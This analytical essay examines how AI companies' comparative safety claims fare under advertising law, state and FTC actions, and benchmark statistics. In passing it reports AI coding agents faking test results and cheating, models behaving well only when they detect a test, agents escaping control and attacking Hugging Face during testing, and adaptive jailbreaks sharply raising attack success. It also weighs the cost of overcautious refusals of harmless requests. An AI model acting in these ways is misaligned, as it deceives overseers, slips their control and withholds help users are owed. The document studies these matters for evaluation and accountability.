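Bayer's maker, Sterling Drug, advertised that the study had found no significant difference in pain relief, adding that it was "interesting to note" that Bayer had a "somewhat higher pain relief score" after fifteen minutes. The FTC asked for a temporary injunction to stop the advertisements. A trial judge refused, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Sterling Drug* (1963).

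The judges accepted that an advertisement can deceive even if every sentence in it is true. They distinguished this case from Lorillard's because Sterling had printed the study's conclusion in the sentence just before the scores, while Lorillard had given the opposite impression of its source.

The court was probably too generous. A company has little reason to mention a lead of 0.04 unless it hopes some customers will care about it, and the study gave customers no reason to. The judges also accepted the claim that Bayer was "as gentle to the stomach as a plain sugar pill". Upset stomachs followed nine of 829 doses of Bayer and seven of 833 doses of the sugar pill. That difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, so Bayer could have upset stomachs more than twice as often.

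The ruling is also weaker support for advertisers than it first appears, because the appeals court decided only whether the trial judge was clearly wrong to refuse a temporary order. It did not hold that every company may advertise an insignificant lead as long as it admits the lead is insignificant.

Still, the two cases suggest that an AI company could defend "our model had the lowest rate, but the difference from the next two could be due to chance" much more easily than "our model had the lowest rate". Companies presumably leave out the second half because it makes the claim less persuasive.

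### Barclay and the smoking machine

In 1981 Brown & Williamson launched a cigarette called Barclay and advertised it as "1 mg. tar". The figure came from the FTC's test, in which a machine took a two-second puff every minute. The test was meant to compare how much tar two cigarettes would deliver if smoked the same way, not to imitate a real smoker.

Barclay's filter lowered the cigarette's tar figure by drawing in outside air through four channels that opened close to the smoker's mouth. Two competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris, complained that smokers' lips blocked these openings, while the testing machine left them clear. The FTC's outside experts agreed and estimated that Barclay should be rated between 3 and 7 mg. The FTC withdrew the rating, but Brown & Williamson kept the number and changed the fine print to attribute it to "a recognized method".

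In *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the "1 mg. tar" claim for Barclay cigarettes was deceptive. Customers used the number to compare brands, and Barclay gave them much more tar than other cigarettes with the same rating. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (1985), and decided that the FTC didn't need a consumer survey to prove something so clear from the context. A disclaimer would not have helped, because smokers had learned to look at the number and ignore the words around it.

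The National Cancer Institute recorded that other cigarette makers had also found ways to lower their ratings, including paper that burned relatively quickly and so left the machine less to smoke. A safety benchmark can go wrong in the same way, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test, like a filter that works only in a machine.

AI companies' safety claims are harder to judge than cigarette companies' claims were, because there is no single official test for AI and each company can choose one that suits it. Cigarette companies had an official test, so the FTC could show that Barclay's number wasn't comparable to other brands' numbers.

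Brown & Williamson argued that the official test was misleading, and it had some evidence. In a study by one of its consultants, cigarettes whose nicotine ratings differed by a factor of seven produced only a 30% to 40% difference in a marker of nicotine in smokers' blood. Many people had "compensated" for weaker cigarettes by smoking them differently. The judge thought a difference of that size still mattered for health, and added that even very small differences might account for many early deaths across the country. Small differences per user can also matter in total for a chatbot that handles a billion messages a day.

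The same judge allowed Barclay's other slogan, "99% tar free", as long as it appeared without the "1 mg." claim. Surveys suggested that most people took the slogan to mean only that the cigarette was low in tar, which was true even at 3 to 7 mg. A chatbot company might defend "99% safe answers" on similar grounds, though customers would learn little from the slogan.

The appeals court also thought the trial judge's order went too far. The order barred the company from advertising any tar figure for Barclay without the FTC's approval, and the US Constitution protects truthful advertising. A rule requiring official approval for every safety score would probably face the same objection.

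### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have now brought claims of this kind against OpenAI. The claims described below are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the charge that it neglects safety.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. In its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and accuses the company of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested. It also objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a farm or a family tamale business don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. According to PPC Land, the complaint cites a LinkedIn advertisement that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections".

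Some of these statements are easier to challenge than others. OpenAI could plausibly defend "core to our mission" as puffery, although Florida can argue that the phrase changes meaning when it appears beside more specific promises. The claim about always-on protections is much easier to test. If the protections shut off for some teenagers, or never switched on, the claim was false. If they were on but often failed, a court would have to decide how much protection a parent would reasonably expect.

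Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits are separate but share lawyers and large passages of text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They say OpenAI created a façade of safety, and their examples include its former nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

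OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its age-specific protections (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). We can learn little from this average about the small number of teenagers who use it for hours, who are probably the ones most at risk.

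The states' evidence has gaps too. Terrible conversations prove that ChatGPT can do harm, but even a very safe chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would produce some. Florida also cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events misrepresented the news. That figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was less reliable than the others. It also doesn't show how reliable OpenAI had led people to think ChatGPT was.

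Texas followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on October 23. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close Senate race at the time. Elected officials can gain from looking tough on AI, just as companies can gain from looking safe, so the officials' claims need the same scrutiny.

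California's suit of November 16 is about how OpenAI tests its models rather than how ChatGPT treats users. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI says it learned about only when Hugging Face told it. Evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or restrain the models through prompts, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). If OpenAI's description of its monitoring was misleading, similar descriptions by its rivals may be too.

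None of the statements Florida quotes describes ChatGPT as safer than a named competitor, and the other suits seem to rest mainly on similar assurances. The states could therefore win every case without a court deciding how much safer a product must be before a company may advertise the difference. OpenAI's reply bears more directly on that question than the statements it was defending, because the company claims protections that "many other AI products lack".

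### The FTC's questions

The FTC could come closer to examining comparative claims. On the day the eight states sued, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. In the demands, which are more than 50 pages each, the FTC asks about security incidents and safeguards, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Curi's unnamed source said that the FTC also asks for marketing materials and plans to make top executives testify.

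An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concern possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency has not confirmed that they cover marketing. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC may find nothing to object to. But if it has asked for both the marketing and the records of safeguards, its lawyers can compare what each company told customers with what it knew at the time, as METR compared Anthropic's public and private reports.

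Even if the FTC finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. States can often seek money immediately. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so the total could be very large if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

### One error in 100,000

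The best example of a regulator challenging an AI company's safety figure is Texas's investigation of Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised that the software's "severe hallucination rate", the rate at which it seriously misstated something, was below one in 100,000. Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

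The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate, so the settlement doesn't establish that the figure was wrong. Pieces agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would either explain what the figure meant and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check it. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

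A regulator would understandably be suspicious of Pieces' claim, because confirming it would take so much checking. By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. If a clinician took five minutes to check each summary, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years for one person working full-time. A company could reduce this work by having software do the checking or by defining "severe" narrowly, but hospitals would need to know if it had done so. The settlement handles this well by requiring the company to explain the number instead of forbidding it to publish one.

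The FTC brought a related case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had developed the tool on academic writing, and the tool was 53% accurate in independent testing on more general text. As with the cigarettes, customers couldn't rely on the advertised figure because they used the product in conditions for which the company had no good evidence. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims that it couldn't support.

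### California's rule on catastrophic risk

The laws above apply to companies in general, but California has one written for AI developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks and follow them, and may not mislead people about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

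Under SB 53, catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An exaggerated claim that one chatbot is less likely than another to help terrorists make a biological weapon could therefore break this law. A misleading claim about teenagers' mental health or about wrong voting information would not, though it could still break consumer protection law. SB 53 also excuses a company's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so the law is harder to break by accident than Section 5.

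The first public accusation came within weeks. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model couldn't. The dispute shows how much depends on the wording of the framework. The company writes that wording itself, and the vaguer its promises are, the harder it is to show that it broke them.

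The title page of California's November suit cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws are older and broader than SB 53, and state lawyers know how courts interpret them.

### Comparisons that others can check

Under a 2006 European Union directive, an advertisement may compare a company's product with a competitor's only if it isn't misleading, covers products that serve the same purpose, and objectively compares features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". It also may not denigrate the competitor. The directive applies even if the advertisement only implies who the competitor is, so "safer than the leading chatbot" could count as a comparison.

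Customers must be able to check the comparison themselves. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's highest court ruled that if an advertisement leaves out the details behind a comparison, the advertiser must tell people where and how they can readily examine those details. National courts and authorities can also require the advertiser to prove its factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the advertiser doesn't provide the proof.

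A claim based on a private safety benchmark is hard to justify under this rule. If OpenAI used its claim of "74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1" in European advertising, Anthropic could argue that customers can't verify the result without knowing how many tasks the test contained, and that tasks chosen because they were likely to go wrong aren't representative. OpenAI might reply that tests of rare failures have to concentrate on difficult cases, and that publishing the tasks would let developers train their models to pass them. The second point is a real problem for AI companies, whereas supermarkets can publish their prices without making the comparison useless. A company could let an independent tester see the tasks and confirm the result, but no EU court has yet decided whether that would be enough.

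### Whether liability rewards silence

If regulators punish companies for what they say about safety, companies may decide to say less. The current cases give this worry some support. In their case against OpenAI, the eight states use the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Near the front of its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawyer at another AI company might reasonably advise colleagues to keep fewer records of such failures and publish less about them.

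OpenAI may already be more guarded. California complains that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the company may fear lawsuits, want to protect trade secrets or be unwilling to cooperate.

The law of deception punishes companies for misleading claims, however good or bad their results are. Lorillard's Old Gold cigarettes and Sterling Drug's Bayer aspirin both came first in tests that found no meaningful difference between brands. Lorillard lost its case after hiding that conclusion, while Sterling Drug won because its advertisement included it. A company is therefore in less legal danger if it publishes an unflattering result beside its boast than if it publishes the boast alone. Presenting a claim as a discussion of science doesn't necessarily protect a company. Mervis's *FTC Action Requires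 Firms To Report Research Fairly In Ads* reports that the FTC once pursued R.J. Reynolds over an advertisement that discussed a major clinical trial on heart disease.

A company that makes no safety claims takes less legal risk, but it can still break the law by failing to warn customers of dangers. In 1984 the FTC decided that the tractor maker International Harvester had not deceived farmers but had acted unfairly by failing to warn them adequately that hot fuel could spray from its tractors. A practice is unfair only if it causes serious injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Florida accuses OpenAI of both unfair and deceptive practices, partly for failing to warn users of dangers.

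When the FTC began ordering tobacco companies to drop their health claims around 1950, it believed that all the major brands were essentially identical and that technology would keep them that way, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. In 1955 it issued general guidelines. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) associates these guidelines with the end of health claims in cigarette advertising. Smokers heard fewer misleading claims, but a company that made a less harmful cigarette would also have had more trouble profiting from it. AI regulators would make the same mistake if they concluded from a few marginal differences that all chatbots were equally safe.

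The FTC later tried to solve this with its standard smoking machine. In 1970 the big cigarette companies agreed to print the machine's figures in all their advertising, so none of them could gain by leaving out its tar level. But the test was flawed because smokers compensated for weaker cigarettes, and in 2008 the FTC withdrew its support for advertising based on it.

SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. These duties reduce the advantage of staying silent because they also apply to companies that would prefer to say nothing. Regulators could reduce that advantage further by seeking smaller penalties when a company reveals a failure before anyone else discovers it.

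Liability for comparative claims seems unlikely to keep much useful information from the public. A company that worries about defending "safer than X" in court can leave out the slogan and still publish both products' results, the number of tasks and the confidence interval.

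## How to judge whether one AI system is safer than another

A buyer who has both products' results, the number of tasks and the confidence interval still has to decide whether the difference should affect the purchase. Journalists and regulators who want to check a safety claim have much the same problem. They can all use this procedure:

1. Name the harm, and the people who might cause or suffer it.
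2. Before looking at any results, fix the smallest difference that matters, meaning the gap below which the decision would stay the same.
3. Check that the testers used the versions, settings and safeguards that customers will use.
4. Work out whether the gap could be due to chance.
5. See whether the gap appears in other tests, including some with more persistent users.
6. Ask whether general ability explains it.
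7. Count what the extra safety costs, including refusals of harmless requests.
8. Give more weight to testers whom the seller neither pays nor selects.

The order of the first two steps matters because someone who has already seen a gap of 0.6 points can easily decide that 0.5 points is enough.

Suppose a buyer decides that the smallest difference that matters is 1 percentage point. If the confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.0 to 4.6 points, the difference is large enough on that test, and it counts as real if it also passes the other steps. If the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6, any difference is marginal. If it runs from −0.3 to 6.9, the question is undecided because the gap could be trivial or important, and the buyer may want to pay for more testing. A company that advertises an undecided result as a reason to feel safer is still safety-washing.

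### From failure rates to expected harm

To choose the smallest difference that matters, a buyer needs a rough estimate of the harm each product would cause in use. The estimate is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = number of uses × share of uses that are risky × failure rate in risky uses × severity of each failure

In an invented example, a shop wants an assistant to handle a million customer conversations a month, of which 100 (one in 10,000) involve a harmful request. Assistant A answers 1% of those requests harmfully and assistant B answers 0.5% harmfully, so A fails about once a month and B about once every two months.

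A software company wants a coding agent to do 10,000 tasks a day. Agent C misbehaves in 4% of its tasks, for example by faking a test result, and agent D in 1%. That means 400 cases a day with C and 100 with D.

Suppose that B and D each cost $5,000 a month more than their rivals, that the shop spends $1,000 putting right each harmful answer, and that the software company spends $10 on each case of misconduct. Over a 30-day month, the figures are:

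| | Assistants A and B | Coding agents C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Share that are risky | 1 in 10,000 | All |
| Failure rates | 1% and 0.5% | 4% and 1% |
| Failures | 1 and 0.5 | 12,000 and 3,000 |
| Cost of each failure | $1,000 | $10 |
| Saving with the safer product | $500 | $90,000 |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 points | 0.17 points |

The last row shows the smallest difference in failure rate that matters, which is the extra price divided by the number of risky uses times the cost of each failure. For the assistants, this is $5,000 / (100 × $1,000), or 5 percentage points. B fails half as often, but its lead of half a point is far too small to justify its price. D's lead of 3 points is 18 times the smallest difference that matters in its own comparison.

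More severe failures can reverse this conclusion. Suppose the harmful requests come from people in danger of hurting themselves, and each failure leads to a serious injury that the shop would pay $5 million to prevent. B then prevents $2.5 million of harm a month, nearly 28 times as much as D saves. The smallest difference that matters falls to 0.001 points, so B is well worth its price. Some people will object to putting a price on an injury, but a buyer who picks the cheaper assistant has made a similar judgment without stating it.

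Two products' failures can also differ in severity. If one of agent D's 100 daily failures destroys a database, at a cost of $50,000, and every other failure by either agent costs $10, then D costs about $51,000 a day, while C, with 400 failures, costs only $4,000. A buyer should ask what the failures were as well as how many there were.

### Where the numbers come from

Buyers can usually get the number of uses from their own records, but the risky share is harder to estimate. If one conversation in 10,000 is risky, someone who reads 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of finding none. If the estimate of the risky share is ten times too high, the expected harm will be too, but the ratio between two products that do the same work won't change.

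A failure rate from a test applies only to uses that resemble the test. Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios to tempt agents into cheating, so a company can't apply those rates to all 10,000 of its daily tasks. If only one task in 100 offers a similar temptation, the company would expect four cases of cheating a day at a 4% rate and one at a 1% rate.

The software company could learn a lot from a short trial, since a gap of 300 cases a day would be obvious if the company could detect the misconduct. A trial would not help the shop much, because even over a whole year there is about a one in ten chance that assistant A would fail no more often than B. The shop would have to rely on tests with risky prompts, and testers would need about 4,700 independent prompts per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 0.5%.

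If two products cost the same and are otherwise alike, a buyer can reasonably choose the one with the better safety score, even when the gap could be due to chance, because the buyer gives up nothing. A company that advertises the gap needs stronger evidence, since customers may pay more or take greater risks because of the claim.

### Checking the product and the test

A buyer can get a different product from the one the testers examined, even if the name and version match. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. Buyers who get a model through a cloud service should ask whether the test results came from that service. The contract can also require the seller to report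 any change to the model or its safeguards, so that buyers can repeat the most important tests after each change.

A small difference between two models' scores can be due to chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. It concludes that there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference supports this, because it runs from about −6 to 14 points and so includes zero.

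Even when models' scores differ widely, their ranking may change from one test to another. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models' scores differed by up to 38.6 points for avoiding harmful behavior and up to 15.9 points for helpful behavior. But the ranking changed with the benchmark, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each result. A buyer who needs a chatbot for teenagers should look at the results for teenagers, not the overall ranking.

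An attacker's persistence can matter even more. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study by the testing company PRISM Eval, in which software adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked against one model were often less effective against others. If determined attackers are the main worry, testers should therefore get equal time to adapt to each product.

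Buyers can check whether ability explains a gap in safety scores by comparing products of similar ability or finding out what the test measures. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* introduces a method for auditing benchmarks prompt by prompt to find which abilities they measure. Low ability can also produce a good score. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models appeared "safe by accident" because they misunderstood dangerous requests instead of refusing them. A buyer has reason to be wary of such a model even if its score is genuine, since the next version may understand the requests and answer them.

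### What the extra safety costs

Suppose assistant B fails less often than A because it is more cautious, but also refuses an extra 0.5% of harmless requests. B would then prevent half a failure a month by leaving about 5,000 customers without an answer, which is 10,000 refusals for every failure prevented. If a failure means a $5 million injury, the extra caution is worthwhile as long as each refusal does less than $500 of harm. That limit falls to 10 cents if a failure costs $1,000.

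Making a system safer in one way may make it less safe in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that in recent studies, training intended to improve one quality, such as safety, privacy or fairness, consistently made others worse. Buyers should therefore ask for results on all the harms they care about, including those the seller didn't mention.

### Who ran the test

ISED recommends that testers disclose their relationship with the developer. Disclosure is useful, but payment isn't the only source of bias. A campaigning group may want alarming results, and a tester that sells services to developers may want to stay on good terms with them. A test that the developer paid for can still be good evidence if the developer could not choose the questions, see them in advance or suppress the result.

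Most buyers can't afford to commission a large test, but they can ask the seller how large its test was, which versions it compared, and for the full results. If the seller refuses, buyers can reasonably treat its safety claim as unproven. A refusal doesn't mean the product is more dangerous than its rivals, since their sellers might refuse too.

### Four published comparisons

The table below applies the procedure to four of the earlier comparisons. "Real" and "marginal" refer only to the harm and products named in each row.

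| Comparison | Verdict | Main reason | What would decide it or change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom of Gray Swan's cheating test: GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | Real | The gap is far too large for chance or plausible grading mistakes to explain | A test on the buyer's own tasks that found little difference |
| The two leading companies on that test: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | Undecided | The gap could be due to chance, but would matter to many buyers if it were real | Many more scenarios, with the grader's error rate for each model |
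| Best and worst chatbots in the CCDH study of would-be attackers | Real in late 2025, undecided now | The gap was very wide, but the companies have since changed their models | The same scenarios with current products, plus innocent requests and more persistent users |
| Top two grades in the AI Safety Index: Anthropic (C+) and OpenAI (C) | Marginal for choosing a product | The lead is small and comes largely from governance and disclosure | The spread of the reviewers' grades, and direct tests of both products |

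Even with only 25 independent runs per model, the lower end of the interval for the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about 43 points. Differences in ability may explain part of the gap, but that matters little to someone who only wants an agent that doesn't cheat. UK AISI also measures cheating, and counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. If the same models did well under both testers' definitions, buyers would have less reason to suspect that the result depends on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios.

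The gap between Astra and Fable is "undecided" rather than "marginal" because 3.3 points could be important. For the software company above, it would mean about 330 cases a day if the rates applied to all its tasks. A new test would need about 340 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of this size. With five runs per scenario, that would take about 120 scenarios if runs of the same scenario were as similar as in the earlier example. Until someone runs such a test, a buyer with no other preference should pick Astra, but a buyer who slightly prefers Fable for other reasons has no strong reason to switch.

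The CCDH study passes most of the steps for one narrow kind of user, so a parent could reasonably have used its results in early 2026. Now the results are mainly useful to parents for deciding which products to check first.

The Index comparison fails at the first step for most buyers because a company's overall grade isn't specific to any particular harm. The ranking also varies by domain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first in five of the six domains and OpenAI first in the sixth, risk assessment, because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers.

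### Official guidance for testers

Governments have begun to publish advice on testing AI. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run the tests, but NIST also hopes it will inform purchasing decisions.

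The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which include Britain, the United States and the European Union, built on that draft in July. Their guidance is particularly good on fair comparisons. Testers should grade every model's answers the same way, but they may need to adapt the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. They should develop those prompts on different questions from the ones in the final test, calculate in advance how many questions they need, and record whether safeguards were on or off.

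A buyer could turn these recommendations into questions for a seller, but the document leaves out much of what buyers want to know, including attacks on safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. Both Gray Swan's cheating test and the CCDH study therefore fall largely outside the guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members discussed some of the open problems with testing agents at a meeting in Seoul.

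Three other NIST publications fill some of the gaps. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals, which should help buyers who would otherwise start with the seller's scores. NIST has also published a statistical method, meant for buyers as well as testers, that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, NIST demonstrated it on three tests of general ability and none of safety. The third publication, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft that NIST opened for comment from November 24 until February 22. It concerns uplift, or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something ("SI" stands for super intelligence). A measure of uplift is closer to what a regulator worried about weapons needs to know than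 a quiz score is.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, gives buyers a single grade. Ghosh and colleagues write that the grade should help nontechnical people answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad legal advice. According to MLCommons, it has 12,000 private prompts per language for official tests and another 12,000 that developers can practice on.

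The top grade, Excellent, requires harmful answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts. The other grades compare a product's failure rate with that of a reference system, which MLCommons bases on the two best-scoring small open models:

| Grade | Failure rate compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Half or less |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times |
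| Poor | Three times or more |

These boundaries discourage companies from boasting about tiny gaps, since most small differences leave two products with the same grade. But the grades are relative to a reference, so they can change when the reference does, and a buyer can't tell from a grade how much harm to expect. Assistant A fails on 1% of prompts and assistant B on 0.5%. If the reference fails on 1%, A gets a Good and B a Very Good. If the reference fails on 2%, both get a Very Good. If it fails on 0.5%, A gets a Fair and B a Good.

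Chance in the choice of prompts is a minor problem with a test this large. For a product that fails on 1% of 12,000 independent prompts, the interval extends only about 0.2 points on either side. Mistakes by the automated grader matter more, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the resulting uncertainty can span several grades. They designed the grader to miss few harmful answers, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. They point out that the reference system's score has the same bias, which reduces the effect on grades but doesn't remove it. If the grader catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of harmless ones, A and a reference that fails on 1% of prompts both score about 2%, and B scores about 1.5%. B's ratio to the reference rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it gets a Good, the same as A, even though it fails half as often.

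The public results are also old. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in versions from 2024. None got an Excellent. The results are still a reason to check safeguards, because Mistral Large got a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter on its output. MLCommons cautions that a good grade indicates that a system is low risk relative to the reference, "not that it is risk free".

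AILuminate's standard test allows only one prompt per conversation and doesn't include expert attackers. MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak test, but the report on it doesn't name the models, so buyers can't use the results to compare products. Stanford HAI reports that jailbreaks lowered the safety performance of every model tested, including several rated Good or Very Good under ordinary conditions.

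MLCommons' rules on advertising are stricter than most companies' usual practice. A company that advertises a benchmark grade must keep the model's weights, standing instructions and safety features as they were when tested. It must also name the benchmark version and state that results from retired versions are obsolete. If the company breaks these rules, even by accident, MLCommons may publicly correct the record or permanently ban the product.

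In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a risk label that would summarize benchmark results for purchasing departments. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI models. Companies that sponsored the original benchmark could choose to have their systems included in the first results. The published grades show no obvious sign of favoritism, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked below two of Anthropic's models. But buyers would have more reason to trust the label if someone without a product to sell could audit the private prompts and the grader.

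A single label could also hide the result a particular buyer needs. AILuminate gives each product a separate grade for every hazard, and a school worried about self-harm should look at the self-harm grade. A chatbot can earn a good overall grade and still do badly on self-harm if it does well enough on the other eleven hazards.
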